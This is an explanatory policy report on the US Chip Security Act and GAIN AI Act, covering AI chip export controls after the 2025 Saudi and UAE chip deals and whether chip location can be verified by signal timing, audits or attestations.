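# The Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act: Congress and AI chip exports after the 2025 Gulf deals

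## What were the 2025 Gulf chip deals, and were these bills a response to them?

The Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act are 2025 bills in the United States Congress on the export of AI chips, the processors (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that data centres use to train and run AI models. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check an exported chip's location. The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers ahead of foreign ones. In May 2025, the month the Chip Security Act was introduced, President Donald Trump toured the Gulf and backed very large sales of American chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

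The Chip Security Act's sponsors presented it as an answer to smuggling into China, and the Senate version was introduced before the Gulf trip. People often describe both bills as Congress's response to those sales, but that is mostly wrong for this one. The GAIN AI Act was introduced later, so it could have been a response.

### How Washington controls chip exports

An American company may need an export licence, which is government permission, to sell a controlled product abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. It sorts countries into groups, and whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on the destination's group and who will use the chip. China is in the group of countries under a US arms embargo. Until July 2026, the UAE was in a group that BIS restricts over missile technology, and advanced chips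 going there needed a licence. The main concern is diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. The rule capped chip sales to most of the world but exempted 18 allies and partners, according to The Hill's *Cotton unveils legislation requiring location verification for advanced AI chip exports*. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was dropping the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS also announced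 new guidance on protecting supply chains against diversion.

BIS also promised a regulation to formalise the withdrawal, but issuing it took eighteen months. Most of the rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, the regulations required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but BIS enforced the requirement only for certain country groups and for companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

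Congress can change any of this by statute. Supporters of a bill can try to pass it on its own, through committee and both chambers, but most such bills fail. Or they can attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which passes every year. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, passed this way as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

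### The deals of May 2025

Trump's first stop was Riyadh, for the Saudi-US Investment Forum on 13 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) put the Saudi commitment to invest in the United States at $600 billion. Its list of deals included $80 billion of technology investment in both countries by companies including Google, Oracle and the chipmaker AMD. The list did not include the day's largest chip announcement, which came from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia (2025) announced that Humain planned data centres with up to 500 megawatts of capacity and "several hundred thousand" Nvidia GPUs over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips.

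Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. The first gigawatt was to come from a consortium under G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, with American partners. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. Lennart Heim of the Rand Corporation, a think tank, estimated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as The National (2025) reported. At that rate, the first gigawatt could support up to 500,000.

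The best-known figure for the UAE's chip allowance is 500,000 a year, but its source is weaker than those for the other figures. *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* attributes it to two unnamed people who described a draft to Freifeld. Under the draft, the UAE could import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year from 2025, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle for data centres in the UAE. A Bloomberg report that Fortune (2025) carried on 13 May gave the same yearly total and added that it far exceeded the limits in the Biden-era rules. The UAE deal is therefore linked to the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, since imports on this scale would have been hard to reconcile with the rule's caps.

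### From announcement to licence

Chip exports to both countries still needed approval after the deals were announced. Commerce was slow to approve exports to G42 even then, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg, as cited by TechInformed, reported that licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips were issued for the UAE under the May agreement, but only after the UAE had committed to a matching investment in the United States. The UAE's overall investment pledge was $1.4 trillion, compared with an annual GDP of roughly $540 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

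The approvals with clear numbers date from 19 November 2025, when the Saudi crown prince was in Washington. The Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance. The statement does not specify the requirements.

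The 35,000 chips approved for Humain would cover the first phase of the May plan almost twice over. But on the same day Humain said it meant to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*), and 35,000 is about 6% of that. For G42, 35,000 chips is about a third of what the draft allowance would have given it in a single year.

The US then began to treat the two countries differently. On 10 July 2026 BIS exempted a list of buyers in the UAE from the licence requirement. The list, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), consists of the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the list. The approval for G42 and Core42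 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and the notice requires the two to become American companies by that date or apply again. Saudi Arabia received no such exemption, but Humain has still announced plans to expand. In October 2026 it announced a plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, with the first phase due to start before the end of the year. Of that capacity, 50 megawatts is for an American customer that Humain did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

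Since 19 November 2026, a further rule has required a licence anywhere in the world, including in the Gulf, for advanced chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. G42's place on the July list is unlikely to exempt it, because the July notice leaves in force all licence requirements that depend on a chip's end use, including this one.

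These figures are all ceilings or plans, not counts of delivered chips, so it is hard to say how much of the hardware promised in May 2025 is now operating.

### The case against the deals, and the administration's answer

The main objection from the start was diversion. The Bloomberg report of 13 May mentioned concern that the UAE's chips might end up in Chinese hands, and two days later Malay Mail (2025), carrying the Reuters story on the draft allowance, noted opposition on national security grounds. One fear about G42 was that chips would leave the UAE, and another was that they would serve Chinese customers from inside it. In Humain's case, some security experts pointed to Saudi Arabia's defence technology agreements with China and to the Saudi companies, including the oil giant Aramco, that openly use Chinese AI models.

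In Congress, this objection was also raised by Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. When BIS lifted the licence requirement in July 2026, she cited "reported concerns about the diversion of sensitive technology to China" and alleged that the Emirati royal behind both G42 and the investment company MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new regime would end debate within the administration over licences for companies like G42. Critics of the deals object to this because a licence application gives officials the chance to refuse a sale.

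Republicans were uneasy about chips passing through third countries before the deals. On 30 January 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to ask the national security adviser for stronger controls on shipments through high-risk third countries (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips*, 2025).

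Another objection, unrelated to China, is that chips sent to Abu Dhabi are unavailable to American data centres. This worry is behind the GAIN AI Act. Trump seemed to share it in November 2025, when he told *60 Minutes* that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", referring to the most advanced chips. That was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's plans for the UAE, and within three weeks his Commerce Department had approved the sales to G42 and Humain.

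The administration answered these concerns by arguing that the rest of the world should build on American technology. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, promised in May 2025 to share it with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded to the worry about diversion by citing security guarantees in the UAE agreement. When the Commerce Department approved the November sales, it spoke of continued American dominance in AI and of exporting the whole American "technology stack", meaning chips and the software and services that run on them. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" (Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). The July 2026 rule addresses the loss of computing power at home with little more than an assurance that the American build-out will not suffer.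 The draft allowance addresses it better, because it would have sent four-fifths of the UAE's chips to American companies, though for data centres in the UAE.

### Did the bills respond to the deals?

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, five days before the Riyadh forum, so the bill could not have been a response to the announcements made there. It could have anticipated them, since American companies and Emirati officials had been pressing for chips for months, but Cotton gave no sign of that. His press release, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), is about keeping chips from "adversaries like Communist China" and does not mention the Gulf.

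Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the House companion to Cotton's bill on 15 May with seven cosponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The eight were evenly split between the parties and included Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi. They presented the bill as a response to chip smuggling, although they introduced it on the day of the unveiling in Abu Dhabi, which makes a link to the Gulf deals harder to rule out. The House Select Committee on China's *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025) states that the legislation "responds to ongoing reports of AI chips being smuggled into China". Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described its aim in the same way.

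The committee also tied the bill to its own recent investigation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It had published its findings on 16 April, four weeks before the Gulf trip, and had demanded answers from Nvidia about DeepSeek's chips at the same time (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025)). Neither the committee's release on the bill nor Cotton's mentions the Gulf.

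A press release doesn't fully explain anyone's motives, and the Republican sponsors had an obvious reason to avoid a dispute with their own president during a foreign tour. But the bill's text supports the same reading. The opening section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, in the version Huizenga's office published, states that better chip security could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners. Cotton also spoke of expanding access to American technology. In March 2026 Huizenga said the bill "directly supports" Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Whatever the sponsors privately thought about Abu Dhabi, they presented the bill as a way to export more chips safely, which is close to what the administration said it was doing in the Gulf.

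The end of the AI Diffusion Rule may better explain the timing of Cotton's bill. He introduced it the same week the administration confirmed that it planned to repeal the rule, and The Hill reported the two together. Cotton came close to making the link himself when he wrote on X that expanding access to advanced technology "can't come at the cost of our national security". Still, the connection is The Hill's inference, and the DeepSeek investigation was under way well before then. Hancock, writing in November 2026, lists the Chip Security Act among the measures lawmakers were pressing while Gulf governments feared a slowdown in approvals. That account concerns the bill's possible effect on the Gulf and gives little evidence of why it was written.

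The GAIN AI Act appeared in the Senate's version of the NDAA in September 2025, four months after the Gulf deals. Its premise that American buyers should come first is consistent with objections to half a million chips a year going to the UAE, but equally consistent with objections to sales to China.

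## What would the Chip Security Act require, and can a chip's location be verified?

The Chip Security Act would make chip sales abroad, including those to the Gulf, conditional on someone being able to check that the chips have not been diverted. It would not cap or ban sales to the Gulf. The sponsors have loosened the condition considerably since May 2025. Rough location checks look feasible, and the evidence for this is now stronger than the industry's public statements suggest. But a location check doesn't show who is using a chip, which is half of the worry about the Gulf.

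### The bill as introduced

The U.S. Senate bill of May 2025 covers products listed under four export classification numbers, the codes BIS uses for controlled goods, or under any successors to those numbers. These products include advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Within 180 days of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require each product to have a chip security mechanism that verifies its location. A product would need the mechanism before it was exported to a foreign country, moved from one foreign country to another, or changed hands within a foreign country.

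Under the bill, a chip security mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or a physical measure. The secretary could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so Cotton was asking companies to use existing methods.

Within the same 180 days, Commerce would also have to require anyone with a licence or other authorisation to report promptly to BIS any credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been tampered with. Tampering includes attempts to fool the location check.

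Commerce and the Defense Department would have a year from enactment to study further mechanisms. These include workload verification (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing) and ways to change how a smuggled chip functions, possibly by slowing or disabling it. The study would have to cover costs, effects on performance, any new security vulnerabilities, and the price a smuggler would pay to defeat each mechanism at scale. If the secretary judged a mechanism appropriate, Commerce would have to require it within two years of finishing the study.

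Finally, the bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user, and to make licence holders supply the information.

### What the sponsors gave up

Most of the concessions predate the committee vote of March 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text from July 2025, already doubled the deadline to a year and allowed on-site audits. It also added assurances that the bill did not call for kill switches (which turn a chip off remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a set area) or location hardware. But the draft still required verification of a chip's location and kept reporting mandatory. Those requirements were softened later, in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved and in the amendment that Huizenga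 offered to the NDAA in June 2026.

| | May 2025 bill | Committee version, March 2026 | NDAA amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress due at 210 days |
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same |
| Limit on the requirement | Techniques feasible at enactment | Also "to the maximum extent practicable" | Also only as far as Commerce's own recommendations go |
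| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Better mechanisms later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The longer deadline gives the industry and BIS more time, which BIS probably needs, given how long it took to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule.

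Allowing audits is a larger concession, because verification would no longer have to rely on the chip itself. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Commerce could accept periodic on-site audits, signal checks, or periodic attestations from an American company that all its chips are accounted for. A company that attests would have to keep continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Commerce could also approve other mechanisms, or combinations of them.

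The June amendment narrows the bill by changing what a mechanism must verify. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the commerce secretary names. If someone moved chips from Abu Dhabi to Malaysia without permission, the May 2025 bill would require a mechanism that could reveal the move. The June amendment would not, unless Commerce had named Malaysia.

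Perhaps the most generous change is the initial assessment in the June amendment. Commerce would start it on enactment, consult industry, and recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective. The main requirement would apply only to the extent that it matched those recommendations, so an administration that disliked the policy could recommend very little. The administration could also waive any requirement, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and the figures behind the decision.

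Some of the June amendment's changes would be tougher on the industry. Commerce could demand information for its records from anyone who designs, makes, sells, ships or guards the chips, not only from licence holders. Under the amendment's optional reporting rule, a company would have to report when a mechanism still failed to confirm that a chip was safe after a reasonable time for repairs, whereas the May 2025 bill requires a report only once there is credible information that something has gone wrong.

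The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff and $12 million through 2031 to carry out the committee's version. The office expects BIS to deny more export licences under the bill, but very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

### What it would mean for a Gulf data centre

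The condition would apply to exports to every foreign country, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The June amendment would let Commerce vary the mechanism by region and company according to the risk of diversion, so a Saudi buyer could face closer checks than a British one. The condition would mostly not apply to chips that had already arrived, unless their owner later moved them to another country or sold them.

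The main requirement applies when a chip is exported, whether or not the exporter needs a licence. New chips for the UAE buyers that BIS exempted from licensing in July 2026 would therefore still need a chip security mechanism. The reporting duty in the May 2025 bill might not cover those shipments, because it applies only to people with "a license or other authorization", but the June amendment has no such limit.

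An American operator such as Microsoft could comply fairly easily if it ran its own data centre in the UAE and kept control of the chips, because it could attest that they were all there. Humain could do the same only if the secretary found it reliable, and would otherwise need audits or signal checks. G42 might qualify to vouch for its own chips if it moved its headquarters to the United States before its exemption lapses.

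None of these mechanisms would catch a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, because the chips would be where they should be. The May 2025 bill included a study of workload verification that could have led to a remedy, but the June amendment omits it. The amendment's initial assessment must look for ways to detect both illegal access and diversion, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion.

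### Timing a signal

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location remotely is to time a signal, or "ping". A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the reply took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. The greatest possible distance is therefore:

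distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km of the server. If the owner has registered a chip in Riyadh but it is in Shanghai, about 7,200 km away, a challenge from a server in Riyadh has to travel 14,400 km there and back, which takes at least 72 milliseconds. The smuggler could use a computer in Riyadh to answer for the chip, but without the secret key, that computer would have to forward the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the reply.

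As GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) explains, someone cheating can add delay to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. Radio links can carry a signal at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would take a 2-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within 300 km. Even at that speed, the reply from Shanghai would take 48 milliseconds.

A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because cables detour around mountains and seabed obstacles, networks get congested, and equipment inside the data centre adds delay. A chip in Riyadh might sometimes take 72 milliseconds to reply, so the server has to repeat the test and use the fastest replies. Testing from several servers in different places narrows the location further. Each server's fastest reply time sets the radius of a circle around that server, and the chip must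 be where the circles overlap.

Published estimates suggest the method has modest accuracy. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters in May 2025 that it would give a general, country-level location, which he considered far more than BIS has. That is probably accurate enough to confirm that a chip in the Gulf is not in China. Riyadh is roughly 3,000 km from China's western edge, so a chip whose reply reached Riyadh over fibre in under 30 milliseconds would have to be outside China. In Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, the same method would need much finer timing.

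The chip's key may be the weakest point. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel note that an adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. A computer in Riyadh with a copy of the key could then answer at once while the chip ran in Shanghai. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. These results are promising, but a large data centre would be a much harder test.

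Pings also work only when a chip is switched on and connected. Avellar writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A data centre cut off from the internet could not answer them at all. Avellar suggests using pings as a cheap first check, then ordering a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. On-site inspections are effective but expensive, and video is cheaper but easier to fake. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer describes another option, in which neighbouring systems keep checking on one another. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together, but the owner would know only that the machines were still together, not where they were.

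### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, is the bill's most prominent opponent. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms." The objection applies more to the May 2025 bill than to the version the committee approved later that month, since audits and attestations put nothing on the chip. However, Commerce would choose the mechanism and could still choose pings.

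Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of pings on Nvidia's H100 chips, using a feature that already lets modern GPUs prove their identity. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded in 2024 that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

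Trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. The nonprofit is right, but a demonstration on a few chips would not show how often the system would raise false alarms across several hundred thousand. The initial assessment in the June amendment is a reasonable way to find out, provided that Commerce runs tests as part of it.

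Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology have backed the bill in a letter, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, which summarises an NBC News report from June 2026. They argue that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive. The six companies could profit from a tracking mandate, so their support is weak evidence that the mandate is wise. It is somewhat better evidence that chips can be tracked, since these companies might have to do the tracking.

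Nvidia's own software is stronger evidence that chips can be located. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Since November 2026 Nvidia has required non-US neoclouds (specialist AI cloud firms) to use it. Monitoring a cooperative customer is easier than catching a smuggler, who could refuse to run the software or feed it false data. Once every customer has to run it, though, a chip that stops reporting is a reason to investigate.

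Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the House bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the location requirements. He said their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that these representatives were working with him on the technical questions. Foster wants the bill to pass, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. His account would settle little on its own, but it is consistent with the H100 demonstration and Fleet Intelligence. Together, they make "potentially infeasible" hard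 to defend for country-level checks, though they do not show that the checks would withstand a well-funded attempt to extract the keys.

### Is it safe, and is it worth doing?

In public, Nvidia has focused more on security. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 company blog post that back doors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington nonprofit, has warned that the required mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities. A related worry is that foreign buyers would stop trusting American chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cautions that premature chip-level controls could undercut the administration's effort to promote American technology abroad.

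When a server pings a chip, the chip confirms its identity, but the server gains no power to turn it off. The Center for AI Safety points out that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, so a location check would add little to what they send. Any new code can still contain flaws, and Cotton's bill addressed this risk by requiring Commerce to study new vulnerabilities in any further mechanism.

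The June amendment says the bill should not be read as ordering Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring either under its other powers. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which a GPU could not connect without a valid licence. That is close to what Nvidia warns about, so foreign buyers have some reason to wonder whether location checks might lead to further controls.

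Nvidia also disputes the need for such measures. In October 2026 it called diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power that China already has. The paper by GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that smuggled chips supply up to 40% of China's capacity for training AI models. That is an upper bound, and nobody has a good count. This uncertainty is an argument for cheap checks, which would help to measure the problem. According to Bot Mutiny, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, found in September 2026 that pings would be the most cost-effective option. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but describes them as a strong deterrent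 at low cost, particularly for large data centres.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the committee's version would allow far too much time for implementation. If the bill became law in December 2026, the main requirement might not take effect until December 2027. Improved mechanisms could take until late 2030, when Humain's original five-year programme would already be over. Commerce could act before these deadlines, but the bill wouldn't require it to.

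Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", because an operator who knows the date can prepare for it. GeoComply cites a report in The Information alleging that DeepSeek obtained chips from data centres outside China, where workers dismantled them and shipped them on after they had passed inspection. Commerce could order surprise visits under the same wording, but BIS, which Avellar notes has a small budget and outdated technology, could not make many. A visit also shows only where a chip is on that day. Frequent pings would cover the time between visits, and at a large site in the Gulf, far from China, the combination would be difficult to evade without breaking into the chips.

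## What would the GAIN AI Act have required, and would it have covered Gulf buyers?

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to certain foreign ones. Every version covered sales to China. The version the Senate passed in October 2025 might also have covered a Gulf state, but only if US intelligence linked that state to a military or intelligence facility of a country such as China. The last version covered neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE, and would have made it easier for some American companies to ship chips to either country.

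### What an exporter would have had to certify

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren submitted their text on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to S. 2296, the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2026. It appears in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). A company that wanted a licence to send advanced chips to an arms-embargoed country, or to another "country of concern", would have had to certify that:

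- American buyers had a right of first refusal, meaning that they could take the chips before the foreign buyer did. The exporter had to give notice of the sale, including the price and quantity, and wait at least 15 business days for Americans to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms.
- It had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one, and could not foresee the sale causing a backlog or cutting production for Americans.
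- It was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

BIS would have had to deny any application that lacked the certification. It would also have had 90 days to write detailed rules and provide for an online portal where Americans could see planned sales and ask to buy.

The backlog condition would probably have restricted sales the most. The notice period would have delayed a sale by three weeks, but an exporter with a backlog of American orders could not have certified at all, even if no American buyer wanted the particular chips on offer. The Act would have worked much like a ban on selling to China during a shortage, but would have meant only a delay and some paperwork when chips were plentiful.

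Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) and the law firm Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* list another condition, that foreign buyers not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their home market. The September text does not include this condition, and *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025) does not mention it when summarizing what the Senate passed. The condition may come from another draft.

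Whether a chip counted as advanced depended on its speed. The main measure, total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length of those operations in bits. A chip that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 16,000, which is about the score of Nvidia's H100. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip qualified if it had any of the following:

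- total processing performance of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6
- total processing performance of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth (how fast the chip moves data to and from its memory) of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700

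The chips in the Gulf deals would have qualified easily. Nvidia's B300, the processor in the GB300, scores about 60,000. The bandwidth test would also have covered weaker chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export limits and sold to China.

### Would Americans have come before all foreign buyers?

Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) correctly reported on 9 September that the bill's certification requirement applied only to countries of concern. Other accounts described the bill more broadly. Tom's Hardware reported that month that American buyers would get priority over all others, including those in Europe and Britain. MacKenzie also described the bill as covering chips sold "abroad" in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation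 (ARI).

The early reports seem to have confused two requirements. The bill would have required a licence for exports to any country outside three BIS country groups, which include most close American allies. It would have required the certification only for exports to arms-embargoed countries and countries of concern. A sale to Britain would have needed neither the licence nor the certification.

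Saudi Arabia and the UAE are outside the three exempt groups, so chips going there would have needed a licence. This would have changed little in 2025, because exports to both countries already needed one, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes. The Act could have mattered by July 2026, when BIS dropped the requirement for the UAE buyers on its list. Under the Senate's text, BIS could have done that only by placing the UAE in one of the exempt groups.

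The bill says that Commerce should deny licences for any chip scoring 4,800 or more, and it names no countries. Tom's Hardware also reported this as a ban on exports to every destination, but the statement is a "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force. Following it literally would have meant refusing licences for Humain's GB300s, which an administration that had just backed the Gulf sales was unlikely to do.

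The certification's reach depended on the definition of a country of concern. Under the September text, a country qualified if the Director of National Intelligence judged that it hosted, or had "the intention of hosting", a military or intelligence facility linked to a country under a comprehensive US arms embargo. Pagano and colleagues give the same definition for the text that the Senate passed on 9 October. The later reports, which described the bill's reach more narrowly, were therefore more accurate, and the Senate had not narrowed that reach between the September text and the one it passed.

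Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE is under such an embargo, so the certification would have covered them only if the director had assessed that they met the definition. The bill did not require the director to publish the assessments, and an exporter could not have told from the bill's text whether either country was covered. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reports that the UAE maintains military ties with China, but military ties alone would not have been enough for the certification to cover it.

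The sponsors then removed the uncertainty with separate bills. Moolenaar introduced one in the House on 31 October, and Banks introduced S. 3150 in the Senate on 6 November with Warren, Cotton and three other senators. Both the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) and the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) define a country of concern as one "listed in Country Group D:5 or E", plus Hong Kong and Macau. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are in neither group. The groups contain arms-embargoed countries and countries that the US accuses of supporting terrorism, about two dozen in total according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025).

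The two bills also dropped the near-worldwide licence requirement and excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centres. They went further than the Senate's NDAA text in one respect, covering any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in a country of concern, wherever the buyer took delivery.

### Three orders for the same chips

Suppose Nvidia receives three orders, each for 18,000 GB300s, the number planned for Humain's first phase. The buyers are Humain, a Chinese company building in Shanghai, and an American cloud company building in Abu Dhabi.

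| Buyer | Senate's NDAA text, September and October 2025 | Separate House and Senate bills, October and November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humain | Licence; certification only if Saudi Arabia is a country of concern | No new requirement; existing licence rules still apply |
| Chinese company | Licence and certification | Licence and certification |
| American cloud company | Licence; certification only if the UAE is a country of concern | No licence under the main chip rules if BIS has designated the company as trusted; otherwise existing rules apply |

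Humain would have needed a licence, as it did without the Act. Nvidia would not have had to offer its chips to Americans first unless the intelligence assessment was unfavourable to Saudi Arabia.

Before applying for a licence to fill the Chinese order, Nvidia would have had to give notice, wait three weeks, let any willing American buyer take the chips and certify that it had no American backlog. Commerce could still have refused the licence. Under the Senate's NDAA text, the certification requirement depended only on the destination, so the Chinese company could have avoided it by asking for delivery in Riyadh. The later bills closed that gap. No version covered Chinese companies renting computing power in the Gulf, because the right of first refusal applied to sales of chips.

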